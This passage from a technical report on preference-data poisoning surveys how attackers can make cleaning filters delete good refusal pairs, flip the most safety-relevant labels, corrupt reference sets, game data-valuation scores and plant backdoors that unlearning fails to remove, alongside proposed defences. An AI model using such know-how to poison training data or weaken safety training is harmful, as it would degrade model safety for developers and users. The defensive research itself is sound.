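An attacker can make a model less safe by causing the filter to delete enough of the pairs that teach the model to refuse, even if no bad pairs get past the filter. The attacker could do this by corrupting the reference set, by planting bad pairs that look like good safety pairs, or by shifting the model until honest pairs look anomalous. A supplier with a right to have data deleted might instead request the deletion directly. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that turns a filter against good preference data, so that threat is still theoretical. The closest demonstration used images.

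### How planted images made a defence delete clean ones

Hammoudeh and Lowd warned that their own defence could be exploited by an attacker who plants data to "trigger excessive, unnecessary sanitization". The defence deletes influential training examples until the model's prediction for a suspicious input changes. This works if the original prediction was wrong, but if it was right, the defence deletes good data until the model gets it wrong.

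They tested this with 150 backdoor images in a training set of 10,000, which taught a classifier to label a car as a dog whenever a trigger was present. They then put the trigger on pictures of dogs. The classifier correctly labeled these pictures as dogs, and the backdoor images made it more confident. But the backdoor images also had an unusually strong influence on the prediction, which the method treats as the sign of an attack. When the method mistook such a picture for the target of an attack, it deleted between 28% and 51% of the clean images, and accuracy fell by 6 to 21 points from about 99%. Against the original attack, it had deleted almost no clean images.

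The mistake occurred in only 5% to 20% of cases, depending on the trigger, but an attacker could keep trying with new pictures. Hammoudeh and Lowd propose capping how much data the method may delete before a person has to investigate. The developer could base the cap on the largest share of the data an attacker might have poisoned, or on how much the loss on separate data rises. They also suggest having a person confirm the suspicious input's true label before the method deletes anything, which would have stopped this attack.

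A cap on how much data the filter can remove protects well against losing a third of the dataset, but much less well against losing a thousand safety pairs out of 100,000.

### How few safety pairs matter

Safety pairs are rare in most preference data, and refusal was the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could clearly reduce by filtering. *SAFER* suggests how few pairs a reward model's safety depends on. The researchers ranked about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets by how much more strongly the chosen answer showed safe features than the rejected one. They then flipped the labels of the top 0.5%, about 510 pairs, and trained new reward models.

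| Labels flipped | Safety score, 1 billion parameters | Safety score, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% at random | 93.2 | 94.7 |
| 0.5% most safety-relevant | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| 1% most safety-relevant | 79.7 | 84.2 |
| 5% most safety-relevant | 71.8 | 75.1 |

The scores come from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The score for ordinary chat stayed within about two points of the original in all the targeted attacks, so a developer who tested only general quality would have seen nothing wrong.

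The researchers did not try deleting the same pairs, but deletion would probably do less damage. In the linear reward model, deleting a pair with a margin of 2 has only 12% of the effect of flipping it. An attacker who relies on the filter wrongly removing pairs would therefore need it to delete many more than the 510 flipped here, unless the filter flips labels instead of deleting pairs.

### Bad pairs that resemble good ones

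Good and bad safety pairs can closely resemble each other, as they do in the preference data for OLMo 2. In one pair that Goodfire's researchers found, the prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the chosen answer complies. In another, the prompt asks for extravagant insults aimed at an annoying person, and the chosen answer refuses. Because both prompts ask for insults, a filter that works by prompt or topic would probably delete both pairs, including the one that rewards refusal.

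The researchers found the same split when they grouped a random sample of the pairs by similarity. Harmful requests formed two clusters, one where the chosen answers comply and the rejected ones refuse, and one where the labels are reversed. Deleting every pair with a harmful request would remove both the pairs that cause harmful compliance and the pairs meant to prevent it.

The resemblance here was accidental, but an attacker could create it on purpose by planting bad pairs whose prompts match those of good safety pairs. The more bad pairs the developer finds in a cluster, the more reasonable it seems to delete the whole cluster, including the good pairs. Deleting whole sources carries a similar risk, because a source that supplied many bad pairs may also have supplied many correct refusals.

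Scores that take the label into account are less vulnerable to this problem. If two pairs differ only in their label, their influence scores have opposite signs. Goodfire's probe also separated the two pairs with requests for insults, scoring the first 0.58 and the second −0.63.

A classifier that learns from examples of bad data can be an easier target. In *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a safety classifier with 1% of its training data poisoned flagged up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless query. In a test that targeted particular subjects, it flagged an average of only 4.7% of queries on other subjects. The classifier screened users' requests, not preference pairs, but the result suggests that a cleaning classifier could have a high error rate in one category and look normal in others.

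### Corrupting the reference set

An attribution filter evaluates every pair against the reference set, so a few bad examples there can do more harm than the same number in the training data. An attacker might be able to add bad examples to the reference set if the developer draws it from a public dataset, or from the same data the filter is supposed to clean.

The linear reward model shows how many corrupted pairs it would take. Suppose all the safety pairs in the reference set have the same feature difference d, and the model prefers the safe answer by a margin m. An attacker has flipped a share q of their labels. A correct pair contributes −σ(−m)d to the reference gradient and a flipped pair contributes σ(m)d. The average is:

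∇L_ref = (q − σ(−m)) d

σ(−m) is the probability that the model gives to the unsafe answer being preferred. If q is larger than this, the reference labels favour the unsafe answer more often than the model expects, so the model appears too confident in refusing. The sign of the gradient changes, and every good safety pair in the training data now scores as harmful.

| Margin m | Share of flipped reference pairs that reverses the scores |
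|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 1.8% |

With 50 safety pairs in the reference set and a margin of 3, three flipped labels are enough. The filter's threshold and the scores of the rest of the data then determine whether it deletes the good pairs.

Ordinary labelling mistakes have the same effect. If the reference set were made of unchecked safety pairs with the 13% error rate that Min and colleagues found in HH-RLHF, the scores would reverse at a margin of about 2.

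The table also suggests two defences. Scoring the data at an early checkpoint, when the margins are still small, forces the attacker to corrupt nearly half of the safety pairs in the reference set. Dividing each reference pair's gradient by its length, as Hammoudeh and Lowd do with test examples, has a similar effect at any margin, because each pair then counts equally.

Experiments on images confirm that some defences are very sensitive to corruption in their trusted reference set. One detector tested in *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) caught 99.95% of poisoned images when all 100 of its reference images were clean. When one of the 100 was poisoned, it caught 3.11%, far worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

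Another defence they tested, MW-Net, is closer to an attribution filter because it uses the trusted images to weight each training example. On a dataset with 20% of its labels flipped, it raised accuracy from 70% to 91%. When 20 of its 100 trusted images were mislabelled, accuracy reached only 82%, a loss of nearly half the gain. Zeng and colleagues measured whether the defences still worked, but not how many good examples the defences discarded.

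People can check a reference set by hand, but not perfectly. Zeng and colleagues found that human inspectors were good at spotting mislabeled images, though they still missed many. The inspectors did little better than chance on images that an attacker had subtly altered without changing the label. A flipped preference pair is more like a mislabeled image, since a reader can see that the label ranks the threat above the refusal.

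Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built a filter that compares training images with a small reference set of examples verified as clean or poisoned. They found that an even spread of clean examples across the classes mattered more than the number of examples. For preference data, this suggests that the reference set should include correct refusals of each kind of dangerous request. A set with only helpful answers to harmless questions could lead the filter to flag correct refusals as harmful, even without an attack.

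### Shifting the model

Some filters assume that the model is usually right and delete the pairs it disagrees with. The reward-gap filter in Yeh and Li's benchmark trains reward models on the dataset it will clean, then deletes the pairs with the smallest margins, so planted pairs can change which pairs it deletes.

Suppose a dataset has 2,000 good safety pairs, and an attacker adds 1,000 pairs with the same features and the opposite label. Two thirds of the labels then favour the safe answer. If nothing else in the data affects these features, a linear reward model learns to predict the safe answer with probability two thirds, which corresponds to a margin of log 2, or about 0.7. Without the planted pairs, the margin would be much larger.

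If most other pairs in the dataset have margins above 1, a filter that deletes the 10,000 lowest-margin pairs out of 100,000 will remove the 1,000 planted pairs and then all 2,000 good ones. An influence score with a sound reference set would protect the good pairs, because the model has become less sure of them and each one now scores as more helpful than before.

The reward-gap filter was unreliable on safety data even without an attacker. On PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting 20% of the pairs raised the average score of the trained model's answers from 6.3 to 6.5, but deleting 10%, 30% or 40% lowered it to about 6.0 or 5.9. Yeh and Li's voting filter uses six external reward models, which would be harder for an attacker to manipulate unless those models were trained on the same poisoned source.

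An attribution filter's scores can also change a lot while the model's accuracy hardly changes. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) trained linear classifiers on features from three image datasets. They then tried to find a slightly different classifier that would give one randomly chosen training image the highest influence score. They succeeded for 64% to 88% of the images while losing at most 3 points of accuracy. The highest success rate was 94%, with a loss of 5.4 points.

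In separate tests on tables of personal data, Yadav and colleagues changed the scores just by multiplying all the model's weights by a constant, which leaves its predictions the same. The reward model behaves similarly. If two pairs have margins of 1 and 3, the factor σ(−m) in the first pair's score is about 6 times as large as in the second's. Doubling the weights changes the margins to 2 and 6 and raises the ratio to about 48, although the model still ranks the answers the same way.

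A supplier of preference pairs has much less power than the attacker in these experiments, who chose the model's weights directly. The attack also made examples look more valuable, whereas an attacker trying to get good examples removed would want them to look less valuable. Yadav and colleagues also proved that some examples' scores cannot be manipulated, whatever the model. Still, the results mean that a model's good accuracy is not evidence that its scores are sound. To check whether the least trusted source has shifted the safety pairs' scores, a developer can train a second model without that source and compare the scores.

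### Counting removals by category

Suppose a dataset of 100,000 pairs contains 1,000 poisoned pairs and 2,000 good safety pairs. The filter removes 80% of the poisoned pairs and 5% of the clean pairs. An attacker then raises the removal rate for the good safety pairs to 50% and changes nothing else.

| Category | Pairs | Deleted normally | Deleted under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
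| Good safety pairs | 2,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other clean pairs | 97,000 | 4,850 | 4,850 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,750 | 6,650 |

Even before the attack, only 800 of the 5,750 flagged pairs (14%) are actually poisoned. Clean pairs outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the clean pairs produces most of the flags. So finding correct pairs among the flagged ones, as Min and colleagues did, is not evidence of an attack.

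Under attack, the filter deletes half the good safety pairs, but its overall false-positive rate rises only from 5.0% to 5.9%. The developer can't observe this rise directly without knowing which flags are wrong. The developer sees only that deletions rise from 5.75% to 6.65% of the data, which a 10% cap would allow. If the filter always deleted a fixed share of the data, deletions would not rise.

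The count of deleted safety pairs is much more informative, since it rises from 100 to 1,000. If the filter's mistakes were independent, chance would usually move this count by about 10 in either direction, so even 150 deletions would be a reason to look closer. But real mistakes tend to cluster, so the developer should measure the normal variation by running the filter on several samples of trusted data.

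These counts only help if the categories separate pairs by what they teach the model. A single category for "harmful requests" would combine the two OLMo 2 clusters, so deleting bad pairs could hide the loss of good ones. The developer needs separate counts for pairs that reward refusal and pairs that reward compliance, ideally divided further by type of danger and by source. A model that was not used in the filtering should assign the categories, because otherwise the same fault may affect both the filtering and the counts.

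Kumar and colleagues published this kind of breakdown for their safety filter. The filter kept 16.0% of the pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF but only 8.0% of those from HH-RLHF, a difference that can't be seen in the overall figure of 11.8%.

Category counts still include some pairs that deserved deletion. To measure wrongful removal, the developer can add a few hundred safety pairs that people have verified, run the filter, and count how many it deletes. If the filter normally deletes 5% of pairs, it should delete about 10 out of 200 verified ones. The developer can repeat the test with a simulated attack by each of the three routes. Yeh and Li call for a public benchmark with partly verified labels, which would allow the same measurement across many filters.

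Researchers should publish these losses next to the attack's success rate. In Han and colleagues' tests against backdoors, only one other defence blocked significantly more attacks than SAGE, but it discarded so much data that the trained classifier's accuracy fell below 50%. In tests of attacks without triggers on a standard image dataset, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the training data.

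### Alternatives to deleting flagged pairs

Besides deleting a flagged pair, the developer can swap its label, give it less weight in training, or send it to a person for review. To compare these options, suppose that all 1,000 poisoned pairs in the example are safety pairs with flipped labels. Suppose also that reviewers judge 90% of the flagged pairs correctly, and that the developer deletes the pairs they judge to be bad. The table shows the share of safety labels that are correct after each treatment, counting a pair at half weight as half a pair.

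| Treatment | Filter wrongly flags 5% of good safety pairs | Filter wrongly flags 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 67% | 67% |
| Delete | 90% | 83% |
| Swap the label | 90% | 60% |
| Half weight | 76% | 71% |
| Human review | 88% | 87% |

Swapping labels works as well as deletion when the filter makes few mistakes, but under attack it leaves the data worse than no cleaning at all. It turns 1,000 good safety pairs into bad ones, much like the attack in SAFER. It would also damage the rest of the dataset. Swapping the labels of all 5,750 pairs flagged before the attack would correct 800 poisoned labels but reverse 4,950 clean ones.

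Experiments support this caution, with exceptions. Yeh and Li used six reward models to check the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. Deleting the pairs whose labels a majority of the models rejected improved the trained model's answers, but swapping those labels lowered the average score from 6.3 to 3.2. Yeh and Li also read 50 flagged pairs from another dataset and found that some of the labels were already correct. But on HH-RLHF, swapping the labels that all six models rejected gave a score of 6.8, compared with 6.3 for deleting those pairs. Swapping also reduced harmful compliance in OLMo 2 more than deletion did.

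Deletion gives a higher share of correct labels than half weight in both columns, but under attack it leaves only 1,000 of the 2,000 good pairs. If the deleted good pairs all concern one type of danger, the training data may contain no correct refusal of that type. Half weight keeps every good pair in training, but the poisoned pairs that the filter caught also keep half their effect. Half weight makes most sense for rare categories, where losing the last few good examples would be worse than keeping some bad ones.

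Human review is the most reliable check under attack because the reviewers' accuracy does not depend on the filter. But at one minute per pair, reviewing all 5,750 flagged pairs would take 96 hours. Reviewing only the flagged safety pairs would take 15 hours normally and 30 under attack, so a developer with limited time should start with those.

An accuracy of 90% may be optimistic. *SAFER*'s rare borderline cases, for example, are likely to be hard for people too. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), two raters reviewed the flagged examples from a set of 200 used for supervised fine-tuning on harmful and harmless prompts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each had marked half of the examples as bad, they would have agreed on about 79%. But the raters also had to interpret the model's internal features, which is probably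 harder than comparing two answers. Giving less weight to pairs on which reviewers disagree is a reasonable compromise.

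## Valuing contributors when they can manipulate the score

A developer who buys preference pairs has to decide what each supplier's data is worth. Data valuation estimates this from how much the data improves the trained model, which is also what an attribution filter is meant to measure. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) notes that researchers have proposed using the same scores to pay contributors and to filter out low-value data.

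When payment depends on the score, suppliers have a reason to inflate it even if they don't intend to harm the model. Several research groups have shown that they can. However, much of the evidence does not support the conclusion that an attacker could get poisoned pairs past a filter just as easily.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Suppose three suppliers sell preference pairs. A and B both sell refusals of the same dangerous requests, and C sells pairs about ordinary helpfulness. The buyer trains a model on each combination of the suppliers' data and records v, the number of points the model gains on a test over the untrained model.

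| Suppliers used | Gain v |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 6 |
| C alone | 3 |
| A and B | 6 |
| A and C, or B and C | 12 |
| A, B and C | 12 |

A supplier's leave-one-out value is the gain with everyone's data minus the gain without that supplier's data. For C this is 12 − 6 = 6. For A and B it is zero, because each can replace the other. Paying by leave-one-out value would therefore give A and B nothing, even though removing both would cut the gain from 12 to 3.

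The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a supplier's contribution over every order in which the suppliers could join. For supplier i among n suppliers, it is:

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of suppliers in the group. A adds 6 points on its own, 0 when it joins B, 9 when it joins C and 0 when it joins both. The weights, in that order, are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so A's value is 2 + 0 + 1.5 + 0 = 3.5. B also gets 3.5 and C gets 5, so the three values add up to the full gain of 12.

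These values depend on choices that have no effect on the final model. Diehl and Wilson point out that a model trained on very little data may be meaningless, so the buyer has to decide how to score it. One software package ignores groups of fewer than five data points by default. If the buyer in the example assigns a gain of zero to any model trained on a single supplier's data, A and B drop to 3 and C rises to 6. Diehl and Wilson also show that a dishonest valuer can search through such choices, with little computation, for one that favours a chosen contributor.

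Shapley values are expensive because n suppliers form 2^n − 1 groups, each of which needs its own trained model. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, reduced this from 511 training runs to 9 for nine sources of preference pairs in UltraFeedback. They train one model π_i on each source, starting from the same base model π_0, and estimate how a group S would score an answer:

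score = log π_0 + Σ (log π_i − log π_0)

The sum runs over the sources in S. The formula is exact if training uses the sources one after another and each round reaches its optimum. In tests on four kinds of model, the errors were at most twice the variation from repeating the training with a different random seed. The resulting values were broadly similar under three reward models, but Tamine and colleagues did not test a dishonest supplier.

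In a simpler scheme, the buyer ranks the training examples by influence score for each test example and pays a fixed amount for each of the top k. A supplier's share of the money is therefore its share of the top-k places across the test set.

### Why unusual data earns more

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a supplier could raise this share. In its threat model, suppliers sell data in rounds, and most of the training data carries over between rounds. The attacker can therefore learn from the previous round, but cannot see the other suppliers' data, the test set, the model's weights or anyone's scores. The attacker must also start from real examples and change them only slightly.

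The Shadow Attack assumes that the attacker knows how the buyer trains and what kind of data the buyer uses. The attacker trains stand-in models on similar data, then adjusts the examples for sale to raise their scores on those models. The Outlier Attack only requires that the attacker can query the buyer's previous model. The attacker changes each example, but not its label, so that the model is less confident of the correct label.

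The Outlier Attack works because a model learns little from an example it already fits. In the linear reward model, lowering a helpful pair's margin from 3 to 0 raises the pair's score about tenfold, if nothing else changes.

The table shows the attacker's share of the payments, with k set at 100. TRAK is a cheaper relative of the influence function.

| Training data and model | Valuation method | Share before | After Shadow Attack | After Outlier Attack |
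|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression | influence function | 0.98% | 4.77% | 6.31% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | TRAK | 1.12% | 4.67% | 6.68% |
| Photographs, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.95% | 2.13% | 1.76% |
| Smaller set of digits, small network | Shapley value | 1.52% or 1.12% | 4.35% | 2.18% |
| Shakespeare, small text generator | TRAK | 0.35% | not tested | 0.92% |

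The attacker supplied about 1% of the data in the first three rows and 2.5 to 3.5% in the fourth, where the two attacks started from different shares. In the image tests, the attacker's share rose to 185–644% of its original level. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect in the first two rows, but they raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25% in the third, so part of the gain in that row didn't require carefully chosen changes.

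In the text test, the attacker supplied 20 of 6,274 passages and raised its share to 263% of the original. The attack replaced 15 characters in a passage, and the model reads only 64 characters at a time. A reader or a spelling check would probably notice such changes, unlike the changes to the images. None of the tests used preference pairs.

The attacker sees only the old model, but the buyer calculates payments on a new one. Wang and colleagues prove that changing one of n training examples alters the influence scores by at most order 1/n. This bound holds for the changed example, scored on the old and the new model, and for all the unchanged ones. It grows in proportion to the number of examples the attacker changes. A score inflated on the old model should therefore still be inflated on the new one if the attacker supplies only a small part of the data.

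The theorem does not guarantee that the attack will inflate the score. It also assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Language models do not have such a loss. The evidence that the attack works on neural networks comes from the experiments.

In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) exploited the same preference for unusual data. A memorisation score measures how much more likely a model is to label an example correctly if it was trained on that example. Do and colleagues raised the scores of images by changing only the seller's own data, without knowing exactly how the buyer would calculate them. They also proved that if a model is accurate enough, some new examples will always get high scores.

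### Copies and false names

A supplier can also raise its payment by changing who appears to have supplied the data. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example with two suppliers whose data is worth 1 together and nothing separately. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one supplier splits its data between two accounts, all three accounts become necessary and each gets 1/3, so that supplier receives 2/3. With k accounts, it would receive k/(k + 1).

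Burnat and Davidson use this example to prove that no payment rule can give every account exactly its Shapley value and also make false names unprofitable in all cases. Lee et al. call this kind of splitting a shell company attack in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) and propose a group value that resists it.

Burnat and Davidson propose grouping identical or very similar examples and calculating values for the groups instead of the accounts. In tests on artificial data, suppliers who spread copies and near-copies over several accounts earned 1.74 times their honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times with grouping. Grouping cannot detect a supplier who divides different examples between accounts, because nothing in the data links the accounts. The buyer would need other evidence, such as payment details or identity checks.

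Copying can hurt another supplier too. Suppose B in the earlier example wrote no refusals and downloaded A's instead. With only A and C in the market, A's leave-one-out value would be 9 and its Shapley value 7.5. After B offers its copy, these fall to 0 and 3.5, and B collects 3.5 for data that adds nothing.

### Manipulation by whoever trains the model

*Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav et al., 2026) describes an attack that changes the model's weights, so the attacker must control the training. Only the developer's own staff, or an outside firm that trains a model to value the data, could do this. Either might do it in return for a share of one supplier's payment.

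Yadav and colleagues raised the chosen example's score and also lowered the scores of every example ranked above it. When they aimed for the top ten places and allowed a loss of at most 3 points of accuracy, raising the score alone succeeded for 44% to 64% of the chosen images. The full method raised the success rate by 20 to 24 points, though part of the gain came from trying several starting points.

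A dishonest valuer who simply reports false scores risks being caught. Yadav and colleagues show that an auditor could detect this in logistic regression by supplying test examples, because honest scores have a mathematical structure that invented ones would probably lack. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, describe a more general check. A party with a lot of computing power calculates the attributions, and a buyer with much less computing power tests them by asking a series of questions. If the other party departs from the protocol, the buyer either detects this or still gets accurate attributions, except with a small probability that can be set in advance.

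To guard against a manipulated model, Yadav and colleagues suggest either a cryptographic proof that the training was honest or a check that the model is at a minimum of its training loss. The check would be hard to use for language models, because even honestly trained ones are usually not at a minimum.

### False reports in collaborative training

In federated learning, suppliers keep their data and send model updates to a central server. To calculate leave-one-out or Shapley values, the server needs results for many combinations of data, and it relies on suppliers to use the data it requests. In a data overvaluation attack, a supplier exploits this reliance to make its data look more valuable. Burnat and Davidson note that both methods are vulnerable.

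The formulas allow this because good results with a batch of data raise its value, and good results without it lower its value. Suppose a supplier has two batches and the server values each separately. The supplier can train properly when the server requests training on both batches and badly when it requests only one. The missing batch then looks essential, even if it adds very little.

Truth-Shapley is a variant of the Shapley value designed to remove the incentive to lie. Its guarantee is Bayesian, meaning that honesty earns a supplier the highest payment on average, given the supplier's beliefs about the others. Lying might still earn more in a particular case, or if those beliefs are wrong.

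In a related mechanism for Bayesian models, a supplier maximises its expected Shapley value by submitting data that reflects what it really knows. This guarantee requires scoring the data on a validation set that the suppliers have not seen. It also requires a condition on what suppliers believe about each other, because each supplier's Shapley value depends on the others' data too. A buyer of preference pairs could keep its test set secret, but would find it harder to check the condition on beliefs. Such guarantees also assume that suppliers want money, whereas a poisoner who wants to change the model may accept a lower payment.

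Suppliers who submit honest data may still misreport what it cost to produce. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy) shows that payments based on leave-one-out or Shapley values give suppliers a reason to do this.

In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) inflated one participant's measured contribution without having it give the server any false answers. The participant added a few synthetic examples of classes that were rare or missing in its own data, and tuned them so that its updates resembled the model's recent progress. The model's accuracy stayed about the same. Most honest participants' shares fell, although a few stayed level or rose slightly.

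### Can the same tricks get bad pairs past a filter?

A filter appears to be easier to attack, because a poisoned pair only has to stay out of the worst 5% or so, whereas Wang and colleagues had to move examples into the top 100 out of about 11,000. But they kept the correct labels on their examples, partly because mislabelled examples tend to score as harmful, and an attribution filter is meant to remove harmful examples.

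The Outlier Attack would probably backfire on a poisoned pair. A smaller margin increases the size of a pair's score without changing its sign, so a harmful pair looks more harmful. To hide a harmful pair, an attacker would want the model to fit it well, so that its score shrinks towards zero.

The idea behind the Shadow Attack applies better here, because the attack adjusts examples to score well on a stand-in for the test set. An attacker might do the same with poisoned pairs, but each pair would have to help on the reference set and still do harm elsewhere, which is difficult if the reference set covers the behaviour the attacker wants to change. Hammoudeh and Lowd's adaptive attacker tried something similar with images and reduced detection only slightly. If the reference set does not cover the behaviour, as with an unknown trigger, the poisoned pairs may score near zero without any manipulation.

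A pair can also earn a high payment despite a poor average score. Suppose a pair helps on 10 reference examples by 5 units each and harms 90 others by 1 unit each. It could earn a paid place on each of the 10, but it does 40 units of net harm, and a filter that adds up the scores would flag it. In Wang and colleagues' text test, the attack won more paid places on 39% of the test passages and fewer on 15%.

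Some filters would delete the examples that earn the most. The reward-gap filter deletes pairs with small margins, the kind the Outlier Attack produces. Zhang and colleagues drop the highest-scoring pairs as well as the lowest. Do and colleagues note that mislabelled examples are among those a model is more likely to memorise, so a buyer who pays for memorised data may be paying for mistakes that cleaning is meant to remove.

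Making other suppliers look worthless is a different problem from raising one's own score. When the buyer divides a fixed sum, one supplier's gain is a loss for the rest. In the first row of the table of attacks, the Outlier Attack cut everyone else's combined share from 99.02% to 93.69%. But if the theorem holds even roughly, the honest examples' scores hardly changed, so a filter that deletes every pair beyond a fixed score would delete almost the same honest pairs as before.

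If the filter always deletes the worst 5,000 of 100,000 pairs, an attacker who saves one of their own pairs from deletion causes an honest pair to be deleted instead. An attacker with 600 pairs could cause at most 600 extra honest deletions, and only if the filter would otherwise have deleted all 600 of the attacker's pairs. The attacker could not choose which honest pairs were deleted, so this is a poor way to remove safety pairs in particular.

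Copying is more dangerous. If B copies A's data, both sources have a leave-one-out value of zero. A buyer who deletes every source with that value loses both, and the model's gain falls from 12 to 3. This wrongly removes every refusal in the dataset, and the attacker needs only a copy of A's data. The buyer can prevent it by removing duplicates first and recalculating the values after each deletion. A filter that deletes only harmful data would keep both sources, because a value of zero does not indicate harm.

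False names can also help an attacker avoid a filter that scores whole sources. If the attacker splits 1,200 bad pairs equally among ten accounts, each account's total harm is a tenth as large. The average harm per pair stays the same, but each account's average is computed from only 120 pairs, so it is about three times as noisy. A source that stood out by five standard errors would become ten accounts that each stand out by about 1.6, which could easily happen by chance.

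The attack by Yadav and colleagues carries over most directly to filtering. They found that examples with very high or very low scores were the easiest to move to the top, and the lowest-scoring examples are the ones a filter deletes first. Someone who controls the developer's own training could just skip the filter, so the attack matters most when an outside firm trains the scoring model and the developer sees only its accuracy and the list of scores. The developer could make the manipulation much harder to hide by training a second scoring model in-house and comparing the two lists.

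## Removing data from a model that is already trained

Sometimes a developer discovers bad pairs only after training on them. Suppose the developer with 100,000 preference pairs has released a model, and a user finds a phrase that makes it comply with harmful requests. The developer traces the problem to 600 pairs written by one contributor to the public dataset. Deleting those pairs from the dataset doesn't change the model, because it has already been trained on them.

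The developer can retrain without the 600 pairs or adjust the existing model through machine unlearning, which takes less compute. Most unlearning is approximate and comes with no proof that it worked, except for certified removal, which proves that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data.

### Training again

Researchers judge unlearning by comparing it with retraining. Retraining takes less compute for preference data than for most other data, because the developer can restart from a copy of the model saved just before preference training. With DPO, the developer does one new run on 99,400 pairs. With RLHF, the developer has to train a new reward model and then repeat the reinforcement learning, because the old language model learned from scores that the bad pairs had influenced. If the contributor's data also went into supervised fine-tuning, the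 developer has to restart from before that stage.

The SISA method reduces the computation needed for retraining by splitting the data into parts, called shards, and training a separate model on each. The developer combines the models' outputs and, after a deletion, retrains only the models whose shards contained the deleted data. This works for reward models, whose scores the developer can average. With ten shards of 10,000 pairs, retraining one model takes about a tenth of the computation of retraining all ten. But if the developer assigned pairs to shards at random, the 600 bad pairs would almost certainly be spread over all ten, and every model would need retraining. The developer should therefore keep each contributor's pairs in the same shard. However, each model is trained on only a tenth of the data and may be less accurate.

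### Unlearning without a proof

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight approximate unlearning methods under generous conditions. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier trained on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In the main tests, they poisoned 1.5% of the data.

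Several methods continue training on the clean data, sometimes adding noise or updating only the last few layers. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of the training steps on the poisoned examples, so the model gets worse at them. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter much more for the poisoned examples than for the others.

No method matched retraining against every attack. The table shows results for an attack that aimed to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy.

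| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.7% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
| More training on clean data | 87.7% |
| More training on clean data, last layers only | 71.2% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 10%, no better than guessing |

More training on clean data worked almost as well as retraining here, but it typically failed against attacks on particular images. On GPT-2, no method removed a backdoor triggered by a word such as "Disney".

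Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned data moves a model further than clean data does, and in directions that clean data hardly affects. Their experiments with linear models support both ideas. The same happens in the earlier linear reward model, which has one feature for refusing and another for refusing when the trigger is present. Clean pairs without the trigger have the feature difference (1, 0), so training on them never changes the second weight, which holds the backdoor. Training can only compensate by raising the first weight, and this slows as the margins grow. Clean training does sometimes help, however. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean DPO largely suppressed a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning.

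The usual test of unlearning did not reveal these failures. It checks whether the model's loss on a deleted example is still suspiciously low, which would suggest that the model remembers it. Most of the eight methods did well on this test. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed a more sensitive one, which adds random noise ξ with standard deviation s to some training inputs. After unlearning, it calculates for each of them:

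I = (g · ξ) / (s‖g‖)

g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the original input, without the noise. If the model retains no trace of the noise, I has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With 600 inputs, chance would move the average by only about 0.04, so an average of 0.2 would be clear evidence that the unlearning had failed. None of the eight methods fully passed this test on either model.

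*MUBox* (2025), which evaluates unlearning methods on image classifiers, also found that success varied widely with the type of poison. One method kept the model accurate when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images but not 5,000.

There is less evidence for preference data. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) compares unlearning methods with retraining on preference datasets, using models of up to 14 billion parameters, but does not provide a certificate. Many other papers use DPO for unlearning, which is a different task from removing DPO data. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) explains that these papers make "I don't know" the chosen answer and the unwanted fact the rejected one. This teaches the model to withhold the fact, but does not directly remove what the model learned.

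Before using an approximate method, a developer can test it with planted pairs, as with a filter, and check whether the trigger still works after unlearning. The result applies only to similar backdoors, because each method's success depended so much on the attack.

### What certified removal guarantees

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define removal by comparing two ways of producing a model. One is to train on all the data and then apply the removal procedure. The other is to train without the removed example from the start. Both involve randomness, so each gives a range of possible models with different probabilities. The removal is certified at level ε if, for every set T of possible models:

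e^−ε ≤ P(updated model is in T) / P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε

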